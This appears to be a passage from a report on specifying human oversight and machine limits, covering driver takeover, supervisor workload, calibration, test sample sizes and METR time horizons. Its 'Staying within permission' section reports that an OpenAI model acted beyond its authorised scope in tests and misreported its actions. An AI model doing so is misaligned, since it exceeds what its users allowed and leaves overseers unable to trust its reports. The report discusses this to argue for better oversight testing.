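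Zhang and colleagues also say of their own results that collision risk depends on the outliers. A crash may happen because one driver, perhaps asleep, reacts more slowly than 99.999% of others. The study's averages exclude participants who never reacted. The average gives some indication of the spread, since the two rise together (correlation 0.82), but Zhang and colleagues say their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget. It also cannot show how well drivers took over, and some of the fastest takeovers involved dangerously hard braking or steering.

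Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, found that drivers with a second task responded more slowly and that their response times varied more. They concluded, in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), that designers should look at the whole range of times. But small experiments provide little evidence about the extremes of that range. Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 drivers at a simulated 70 mph and asked them to take over at intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, so the drivers had little time to get bored. Many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled had only about 20 participants. A random group of 20 has less than one chance in five of including anyone from the slowest 1% of drivers.

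A better requirement would give a percentile and the circumstances, for example that 99 of 100 drivers holding a phone regain control within the available time on their first unexpected request. It must also specify what the car does if a driver doesn't regain control in time.

### Believing the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. The takeover figures cannot measure this problem, because a person who is able to intervene in time may still not do so if the car seems to have things under control.

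The same thing happens with advice on a screen. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton School, gave people an AI that produced wrong answers, and people accepted them in more than half of cases, McLeod told El Financiero. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person stops thinking and adopts the machine's judgement. Neither McLeod nor the newspaper column gives the number of participants, so it is hard to say how precise the result is. It also isn't clear how far the figure applies to other jobs. People may accept a wrong answer because they trust the machine too much, or because the question is hard and they have no better answer. A supervisor looking at a cyclist on a video has much better evidence to go on.

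AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks for their users, often ask for permission as they work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop looking closely at them. They also report that experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The approval job they describe is very close to "confirm every crossing", but theirs is a position paper that reviews other people's research, including users' accounts of their own experience, so it doesn't provide a measure of how many approvals it takes before attention slips.

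When nearly all requests to cross are safe, overall accuracy is a very poor measure of a supervisor because it can rank a careless one above a careful one. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe. A supervisor who approves everything without looking is right 99.9% of the time. A careful supervisor who refuses 95% of the unsafe requests, and also one in 200 of the safe ones out of caution, is right only 99.5% of the time.

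It should instead specify how often supervisors accept the machine's proposal when it is wrong and how often they refuse it when it is right. The second rate matters because a supervisor could catch every error by refusing every proposal, but that would stop all deliveries. The company should measure both rates with the screen that supervisors will use on the job. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI more readily if they see its decision before forming their own, so a supervisor who sees "97% clear" above the video may do worse than one who sees only the video.

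### Losing the skill

Bainbridge warned that an expert who only monitors a process may lose the skill to control it manually. The Straits Times reports that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to guard against this.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies linking continued use of AI to weaker critical thinking and less ability to spot abnormalities, as well as early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The last finding is suggestive at most, because brain connectivity during essay writing is only distantly related to the ability to stop a bad action, and people who get help may just be making less effort.

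To show that someone has lost a skill, a researcher has to compare the person's unaided work with what the same person could do before using the machine. Much of the evidence about reliance on AI comes from people who still have the tool, so it shows that they depend on it but doesn't measure any loss of skill. That dependence is still a good reason to worry about their skills, and skill loss is very plausible because people forget what they don't practise.

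New staff may never acquire the skill in the first place, a concern Mitchell and colleagues raise about people who learn a task with an AI from the start. A grocery supervisor hired after the launch might approve thousands of crossings without ever guiding a robot across a road, and then have to guide one past roadworks when its software fails.

The company can specify how well supervisors must perform unaided and how often to check this. It might require every supervisor to guide a robot across a test road once a month, without the software's score, and to do it as well as they did on the day they qualified. Hours of experience, which the company already records, are a poor substitute because a supervisor may spend a thousand hours watching without any practice.

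### How many robots one person can supervise

The number of machines that one person can operate at once is called the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going properly again. (They call this second quantity "interaction effort", because most of it is thinking rather than pressing buttons.)

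A robot alternates between the two. In each cycle, it works alone for the neglect time and then occupies the person for the interaction time, so it uses this share of the person's attention:

interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

If each robot uses a tenth of a person, that person can look after ten. Fan-out is therefore the same fraction turned upside down:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

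Suppose that under "ask when unsure", a robot runs for an average of 360 seconds between calls, counting calls about blocked pavements and locked gates as well as doubtful roads. Each call takes 40 seconds because the supervisor has to work out what has been happening, so the fan-out is (360 + 40) ÷ 40, or 10 robots. Under "confirm every crossing", a robot runs for 120 seconds before it needs attention and the decision takes 20 seconds, so the fan-out is (120 + 20) ÷ 20, or 7 robots.

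Both answers keep the supervisor busy every second of the shift. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. With that as a cap, the invented figures come out like this:

| | Ask when unsure | Confirm every crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | 360 s | 120 s |
| Interaction time | 40 s | 20 s |
| Robots per supervisor, always busy | 10 | 7 |
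| Robots per supervisor, busy at most 70% of the time | 7 | 4 |
| Supervisors on duty for 120 robots, with the cap | 18 | 30 |

The company's business plan assigned ten supervisors to 120 robots, or twelve robots each. To keep up under "confirm every crossing", a supervisor would have to make each decision in about 11 seconds instead of 20 and never pause.

The formula is still too generous, since it assumes that the person starts helping the moment a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell add the time that a robot spends waiting in a queue or waiting for the person to notice it:

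fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If robots wait 20 seconds on average, the number one supervisor can handle falls from 10 to 7 under "ask when unsure" and from 7 to 4 under "confirm every crossing". The 70% cap gives the same numbers. The two corrections overlap, because a supervisor with some time to spare also has shorter queues, so the company shouldn't just apply one after the other. In the aircraft simulation, including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Even with highly automated aircraft that needed a person only for exceptions, the cut was 36%, because people still failed to notice problems. Cummings and Mitchell offer their formula as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person can really control.

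The two times are hard to measure, partly because nobody can see when a supervisor starts thinking about a robot. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure how many robots a person can run and how long each stays active, then calculate the interaction effort from those. Neglect time also depends partly on trust, because a nervous supervisor will step in before the robot needs it. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down, which improves the fan-out figure but delays deliveries. The company should therefore set an acceptable delivery time first.

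### When every robot calls at once

A limit on average workload is safe only if the robots call at different times. Suppose one supervisor has seven robots under "ask when unsure", as the 70% cap allows, and all seven call at once when the street lights fail at dusk. At 40 seconds per call, the last robot waits 240 seconds before the supervisor looks at its video.

Something similar happened to Waymo in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that "a concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added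 to the congestion. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from reaching a fire. The company paused the service at 6 p.m.

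Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. If a request takes an assumed 30 seconds and assistants are busy at most 70% of the time, each car can ask for help about once every half hour. That may be ample on an ordinary day, but outsiders can't check. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies a US senator questioned about their remote assistants disclosed how often the assistants step in.

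The assistants could probably have handled the total amount of work even on the day of the power cut. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, each of the 70 assistants would have had about 50 minutes of work. The problem was that the requests came too close together, which a formula that treats the cars as independent does not account for. Photographs also showed stalled robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, suggests that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if assistants deal with each car separately.

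The queue may be only part of the explanation. CBS News reports that the mobile network also failed and that the cars lost contact with their base. More assistants would not have helped a car that couldn't reach them. Waymo's account doesn't mention this problem.

Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it was first deploying its cars and is now adapting them to its current scale. It is giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This lengthens neglect time in the formula and means that a person checks fewer crossings. Cummings wants more human capacity instead, and in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) she calls for the federal government to make sure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. After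 Waymo cars were caught up in gridlock again on 4 July 2026, the mayor asked California for new standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). A holiday crowd can also get many cars into difficulty at once, though the July gridlock doesn't show that the assistants were overwhelmed a second time.

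The grocery company therefore needs a requirement for the worst few minutes as well as for the average hour. If no robot were allowed to wait more than 60 seconds, even when they all called at once, a supervisor could have only two robots at 40 seconds a call, and the company would need 60 supervisors for its fleet. It makes more sense to ensure that a long wait does no harm. A robot at the kerb can usually wait four minutes if it isn't blocking a wheelchair, but one that has stopped halfway across the road can't.

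### Do people adapt?

One objection to these numbers is that people improve with practice. Laboratory studies often test beginners on an unfamiliar machine, and a supervisor with a year's experience might do much better.

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about one second faster the second time than the first, a large improvement given that the average takeover time was 2.7 seconds. Drivers who could anticipate a takeover request were about half a second faster. Age had no clear effect on takeover time, perhaps because older drivers make up for slower reactions by driving more cautiously.

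But the improvement on the second attempt gives some reason to distrust the average. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers came from drivers who had recently practised and knew that another request was likely. On a real motorway, the request may be the driver's first in months. These experiments are also too short to show what happens over a career. Even *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, by Large, Burnett and colleagues, covered only five consecutive days, with 49 drivers making a commute-style journey each day.

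People also adapt to the machine usually being right, which makes them worse at handling the rare case when it is wrong. The San Antonio driver probably came to trust BlueCruise this way, and people who stop reading an agent's permission requests have learned something similar.

I expect practice to help most when people face a problem often and quickly learn whether they handled it well. Takeovers in a simulator meet both conditions. Supervisors who approve crossings, however, rarely encounter an unsafe one, and most of their bad approvals have no visible consequences. If a supervisor approves a crossing without noticing a cyclist, and the cyclist brakes, the robot still crosses safely and the screen shows another successful crossing.

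## Machine limits and how to state them before design

The robot's software missed that cyclist before the supervisor did, because it had already classified the road as clear. The software's limits are harder to look up than the supervisor's. The limits of a learned component depend on its training examples, and the grocery company has to find those limits for itself.

### How learned components fail

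A learned component, unlike a programmed one, has no written rules for a reviewer to check. Training adjusts a very large number of settings until the component's output fits the examples, and engineers find out how it handles other inputs mostly by testing it.

One common cause of failure is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The newest AI models may be an example. Developers improve them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update that also covers work requiring judgement. One task was to design new tests for AI models. METR's staff considered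 none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is what one would expect from models trained mainly on tasks with checkable answers, although designing a good test may simply be very hard.

Rare cases can cause errors even when conditions have not changed since training, because the training data contain few examples of them. Waymo's driverless taxis met one in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco darkened the traffic lights. Wrong labels make rare cases even harder to learn. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* cites a study of ten widely used datasets that found an average of 3.4% of labels were wrong. Suppose 100,000 training images include 50 of a cyclist towing a trailer. At that error rate, about 3,400 images have a wrong label.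 If one in a hundred of those is labelled "cyclist with trailer", the model learns from 34 false examples alongside the 50 real ones.

A learned component can also be confidently wrong, as Ford's driver monitor was when it rated the San Antonio driver as attentive.

Concept drift happens when the correct answer for a given input changes after release. Before electric scooters became common, an upright figure at the roadside was almost certainly a pedestrian at walking pace, but it may now be travelling at 25 km/h. In a military example from Cummings, software with old training data labels a school as a weapons facility.

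Finally, a small change to the input can mislead the model, as the tape on the speed limit sign misled the Tesla. Cummings calls this "passive vulnerability" because the attacker alters the surroundings without breaking into the computer.

More training data would help with the cyclist's trailer but much less with drift, because the new data will also go out of date.

### Writing down where the machine works

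The operational design domain is the obvious place to start because it lists the conditions in which the system should work. Each boundary has to be something a person or an instrument can measure, such as "roads up to 9 metres wide, with at least 1,000 lux at the camera" rather than "quiet roads in good light".

The company can calculate some boundaries from others. It has already compared the camera's range with the distance that traffic covers while the robot crosses at 1.4 metres per second. The same comparison gives the widest road the robot may cross:

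widest road = detection distance × 1.4 ÷ vehicle speed

with distances in metres and the speed in metres per second. Suppose the camera detects vehicles at 90 metres in daylight and, as the supplier claims for cyclists, at 40 metres at dusk:

| Light | Detection distance | Widest road, traffic at 30 km/h | Widest road, traffic at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90 m | 15 m | 9 m |
| Dusk | 40 m | 6.7 m | 4 m |

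At dusk, the robot can cross a two-lane street 6 metres wide if traffic keeps to 30 km/h. If drivers actually go 40 km/h, the widest road it can cross safely is 5 metres, so the street is outside the domain. The company should therefore use measured speeds rather than the posted limit, and it also needs to add a margin because the formula gives the robot no time to spare.

Within the domain, the company has to state the required performance for each condition, because an average can hide poor performance in one of them. Suppose the robot wrongly classifies 1 road in 2,000 as clear in dry daylight and 1 in 100 at wet dusk. If 5% of its crossings are at wet dusk, the average is about 1 in 1,000, and more than half of the errors come from that 5%. In winter, the share of crossings at wet dusk might rise to 30%. The average would then be about 1 in 300, even though the error rate in each condition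 had not changed.

The company also needs requirements for the data. It might require a minimum number of images of each kind of road user in each kind of light, a second person to check a sample of the labels, and test images from streets that do not appear in the training set. Cummings adds "auditability", a record of the data and models that lets someone check for bias and drift later. She cites research that found at least ten significant subjective decisions in designing such models. Once the product is finished, few of these can be identified unless someone wrote them down.

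The last part is a list of known failures. Each entry gives the condition, what the machine does wrong, how often it does so, the software version, and the person or device that compensates. BlueCruise's 65 mph cut-off should have been on such a list, in a form that drivers could read.

### Known and unknown hazards

The international standard ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, deals with exactly this kind of danger, where every part works as specified and the vehicle still does something hazardous. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For the grocery robot, the four areas might contain these:

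| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An empty road in daylight | Low sun that hides an approaching car |
| **Unknown** | A carnival procession, at which the robot just waits | A cyclist with a trailer, whom the software classifies as a parked bicycle |

Development work moves scenarios from one cell of this table to another. If testers find the cyclist with the trailer, that scenario becomes known but remains hazardous. Engineers can then retrain the software until it recognises trailers. Retraining won't help with low sun if the camera captures nothing but glare, so they may instead exclude low sun from the domain and have the robot wait at the kerb. Either way, the scenario is then known and no longer hazardous. The standard asks developers to make both hazardous areas small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

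The set of hazardous scenarios can also grow. Electric scooters create hazards that nobody has listed, and a retrained model may fail on a road that the previous version handled well.

Ford knew that a stationary car ahead was a hazard when BlueCruise was driving at 70 mph, and left it to the driver to handle. The hazard of a driver holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel was probably unknown until the investigators reproduced it.

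Designers cannot count unknown hazards directly, but they can estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. A rule named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 10,000 recorded crossings contain twelve kinds of hazard, and five of those kinds occurred only once, the chance that the next crossing brings a new kind is roughly 5 in 10,000, or 1 in 2,000. The estimate assumes that future crossings resemble the recorded ones, so it is of little use in a new city.

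### Letting the machine abstain

The "ask when unsure" design relies on the software's confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that of all roads scored 0.99 for being clear, 99 in 100 are clear. If the scores are good, engineers can use selective prediction, in which the software answers only when its score is above a chosen threshold and otherwise abstains, here by calling the supervisor. The share of cases the software answers is its coverage.

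Suppose the company runs the software on 10,000 recorded roads that it would classify as clear, 80 of which are not. Raising the threshold has this effect, again with invented figures:

| Threshold | Coverage | Calls to a supervisor | Roads wrongly classified as clear | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 80 | 1 in 125 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 500 | 45 | 1 in 211 |
| 0.99 | 85% | 1,500 | 15 | 1 in 567 |
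| 0.999 | 60% | 4,000 | 3 | 1 in 2,000 |

Errors fall as coverage falls because most wrong answers have low scores. The company had assumed that robots would call a supervisor at no more than 1 crossing in 20, which means a threshold of 0.95 and one wrong answer in 211. If it wants fewer than one in 1,000, it must choose the highest threshold in the table, and then two crossings in five need a supervisor. This software can't meet both the call limit and the error limit, and the company can learn this from recordings before it builds the office.

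The table holds only for roads like the recorded ones, and even a mild change can spoil the calibration. Among recorded roads scored 0.99, there are 99 clear roads for every one with an approaching vehicle. If traffic grows until roads with an approaching vehicle are three times as common relative to clear ones, and the images otherwise look the same, there will be three such roads for every 99 clear ones at that score. The error rate will then rise from 1% to about 3%.

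Low sun is more dangerous because glare can wash out an approaching car. The image then looks like the thousands of empty roads in the training data, so the model's confidence score is high. The number of calls doesn't rise, and nobody in the office has reason to suspect a problem. The score measures how well the input fits patterns the model has learned, and training doesn't ensure that it will be low when the input is unfamiliar. The company should therefore check calibration separately in each condition and rely on a threshold only in the conditions it has checked.

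### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the requirement is that the robot wrongly classifies fewer than 1 crossing in 1,000 as clear, and testers see no errors in 500 crossings. This result doesn't show that the robot meets the requirement, because a robot that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 would get through 500 crossings without an error about 61% of the time.

To find a sufficient number, call the error rate *p*. The chance that a single trial goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want a robot with error rate *p* to have only a 5% chance of getting through:

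(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For *p* = 0.001, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0010005, or 2,995 trials after rounding up. For small error rates, *n* is close to 3 ÷ *p*. After 2,995 trials without an error, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. This means that a robot with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would pass such a test at most 5% of the time, not that this particular robot has a 95% chance of being good enough.

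The test can also fail good robots. A robot with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has about a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 trials. If the testers plan to allow one error, they need about 4,700 trials.

Ten robots that each cross 50 roads a day would complete the 3,000 crossings in six days. But if the company needs the same assurance for wet dusk, which accounts for 5% of crossings, it has to collect 60,000 crossings to get 3,000 in those conditions, and that takes 120 days. If it releases new software every two weeks, it never finishes, because strictly speaking each release needs a new count. It would have to record difficult crossings and run every release on the recordings instead.

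Deaths are so rare that, by the same reasoning, they are almost useless as a test before release. Ordinary driving in the United States causes roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do better, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. Ford's billion hands-free miles exceed it, but they include at least two fatal crashes, and the formula applies only when there are none. Those miles were also driven on motorways, which are safer than the average road.

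The formula assumes independent trials, but 3,000 crossings of the same quiet street are not independent in the relevant sense, so they show only that the robot can cross that street.

### Limits for AI agents

An AI agent that writes software has no road width or light level to put in its operational domain, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its limit by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR pays professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.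 The horizon measures human working time, not how long the agent can work alone, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance of success, (t ÷ h)ᵇ must equal a quarter, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than *h*. Citing METR's report, the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two figures make *b* about 0.8. If the same curve held at 99%, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute.

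METR does not publish 99% horizons because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR (2026) explains that even the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate, because the curve has only two parameters. As a result, an agent that improves on very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026, at the upper edge of what METR's tasks could measure, as Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* put its 80% horizon at about 4 hours. A manager who reads "16 hours" and hands over two days' work should expect it back unfinished or wrong about half the time.

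A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task of that length may be far from 50%. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again therefore won't fix many of its failures, and a tester learns much more from running six tasks once each than from running one task six times.

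### How far to trust a time horizon

A test can show a machine's upper limit only if the machine fails part of it. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The lower end of that interval is the safer figure to use in a requirement.

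The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although none of these models had changed.

The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a machine. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a more flexible curve. For the models, difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If success changes so little over that range, a small change in performance can move the horizon a long way, which is a reason to be wary of GPT-5's 25 minutes and even more of the half-minute extrapolation.

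A time horizon holds only for the conditions of the test. Models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Without this step, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, has a 50% horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks in the test.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer can score all of them, that none involves other agents, and that very few penalize mistakes. He is right that a figure from tidy tasks shouldn't go into a requirement for messy ones. But he goes too far in concluding that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers, since a model that can't do the tidy version of a job is unlikely to manage the messy one.

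Naam estimates the difference between benchmark results and real work from figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark results are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies, METR's task lengths are still three or four times as long. Naam's adjustment is his own and the two companies may not be typical, but a buyer who has only the benchmark figure would be wise to test the agent on their own work.

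### Staying within permission

An agent that is good at finishing tasks can still do things it isn't authorised to do. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to act beyond its authorised scope without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI gave no new release date.

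Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model also improved on its predecessor by being less prone to stopping before a task was complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles against staying within scope. The two can conflict, for example when an agent can finish a job only by using a service the user never authorised. A persistent agent would use the service where an obedient one would stop and ask.

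The persistent agent would score higher on a test that counts only completed tasks. The requirements therefore need a separate limit, such as "the agent acts outside its permissions in fewer than 1 task in 1,000". Demonstrating this takes about 3,000 varied tasks without a violation. Testers should count violations from independent logs, because an agent that misreports its actions can't supply a reliable count. The grocery company needs a similar limit, because a robot that cuts through a private garden to deliver on time would still be counted as completing its delivery.

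*AI #196*, by thezvi, mentions that OpenAI had released a later version, Astra 6.2, by late November. The release alone doesn't show that OpenAI solved the problem, and a customer who relied on the September reports, whether favorable or unfavorable, would need to look at tests of the new version.

### Dating and revising a limit

Statements about what AI cannot do go out of date quickly. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and in March she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but she considers her forecast much too conservative. The forecast for models that don't write out their reasoning did worse. Its median prediction was that horizons would pass 7 minutes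 by 2028, but Astra's probably passed 15 minutes in 2026.

Once the team has measured a limit that it had only assumed, it should add the date, software version, test conditions and required reliability to that limit's entry. The grocery robot's entry might read: "Release 12 was tested from 2 to 27 November on 3,000 different crossings in dry daylight, on roads up to 9 metres wide with traffic up to 50 km/h. It never wrongly classified a road as clear, so its error rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. This result is valid until the next release or 1 March, whichever comes first."

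The test will also change. One engineer whom Saeeda and Abraham interviewed said that as tools and methods evolve, "the risk analysis will give different scores". If the company changes its software and its test at the same time, it can't tell which change affected the result. It should first run the old and new tests on the same release, then test the new release.

Someone has to do this work after the designers have moved on. Cummings proposes a dedicated AI maintenance workforce to maintain the data, check whether they still represent the conditions of use, and work with testers on the consequences. A company with 120 robots may be able to afford only one such person. That person should be able to narrow the operating domain on suspicion, for example after two odd crossings in fog, but should widen it only after a new test. If an entry expires before anyone has repeated the test, the robots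 should stop crossing in those conditions until someone does.

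## Studying the work before the system exists

Before its service opens, the grocery company can run its software on thousands of recorded crossings and count the errors. Testing supervisors is harder, because the company first has to find out which decisions they will face and what they will need to know to make them. A job description isn't enough to show this, because everyday practice only partly follows the rules that management issues, as Herrmann (2026) points out in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*. Analysts therefore question people who already do similar work, or infer what the job demands from its purpose and surroundings.

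### Asking about hard cases

Experts often describe their work too vaguely to help a designer. Cognitive task analysis is a set of methods for finding out what decisions experts make, what cues they use and what makes the decisions hard. In one of these methods, the critical decision method, an expert goes back over a real, difficult incident, because people recall details of a specific event that they would leave out of a general description of the job.

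*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, explains how to turn such interviews into requirements. Each interview takes about 90 minutes. In the first half hour, the interviewer describes the planned system, asks which of the person's main tasks are mentally hardest, and asks about a challenging incident, such as one with poor communications. The remaining hour is a "knowledge audit", in which the interviewer asks for short, concrete examples. The interviewer might ask when the person was last confused about what a system was doing, which part of the job they would be most uneasy about leaving to a newcomer, or what they would not want a digital teammate to do.

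The guide also tells interviewers to reassure people that the automation will not replace them. This is bad advice if the reassurance might be false, and experts who suspect that it is may not share everything they know.

Analysts then sort the interview answers under nine themes. Observability is whether people can see what the machine is doing, and predictability is whether they can tell what it will do next. Directing attention covers when the machine should alert people, and information presentation covers how clearly it displays what they need. Directability means that people can redirect or stop the machine, and adaptability means that people and machine can cope with surprises. Calibrated trust means that people know when to rely on the machine. Common ground means that people and machine work from the same goals and assumptions, and exploring the solution space means comparing several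 possible responses. A tenth theme, design process, consists of advice to developers, so analysts don't look for it in the interviews.

One Army planner wanted "the ability to fact check before orders are generated". McDermott and colleagues classified this under calibrated trust and turned it into a user story, a short statement of who wants what and why. In it, a planner wants access to the information behind each order, whether a person or a computer supplied it. They also use an automated telescope to show how to write a formal requirement. The general rule is that operators must be able to redirect the machine's tasks. For the telescope, this becomes a requirement that the operator can intervene if it starts to close its dome. A tester can check that, although the requirement should also specify how quickly the dome must respond.

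The guide recommends interviewing at least three to five experts in each role. If a third of all experts have encountered a problem, there is an 87% chance that at least one of five interviewees has encountered it. If only one in a hundred has, the chance is about 5%. A few interviews will therefore reveal common problems but probably miss rare ones.

### An interview with a crossing supervisor

In this invented example, the company tries out ten robots for a month, with two robots per supervisor, and then interviews one of the supervisors about a hard case. At dusk, a robot stopped beside a parked van and called her while she was helping the other robot through a gate. She could not tell why it had called. The road looked clear, so she approved the crossing, but the van hid part of the road and she had no way to get a better view. The connection stalled, and the robot set off three seconds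 later, just as a car came past the van. The driver braked in time.

The analyst writes three requirements:

1. When a robot calls, the screen shows the reason and the previous ten seconds of video within one second.
2. The supervisor can move a waiting robot up to three metres along the kerb before deciding.
3. The robot ignores an approval that arrives more than half a second after the supervisor gives it.

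The third matters most because a car at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in three seconds, which is more than the camera's range at dusk.

The interview shows what kind of requirement the company needs, but the figures are still guesses. Ten seconds of video may be too short for a supervisor to understand the situation, or too long to watch when another robot is waiting. The second requirement also gives supervisors a new task, steering a robot past pedestrians over a delayed connection.

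The supervisor can describe only the near misses she noticed, so the analyst should also watch recordings of crossings she approved and has no reason to remember, ideally with footage from a second camera on the street.

### The five phases of cognitive work analysis

Interviews and observation describe past events and existing tools. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) illustrates this limitation using anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on a US Navy ship. Hutchins recorded step by step how the crew established the ship's position. When the gyrocompass failed, the crew reorganised the work considerably, so a design based on the ordinary procedure would have suited them badly when they most needed help.

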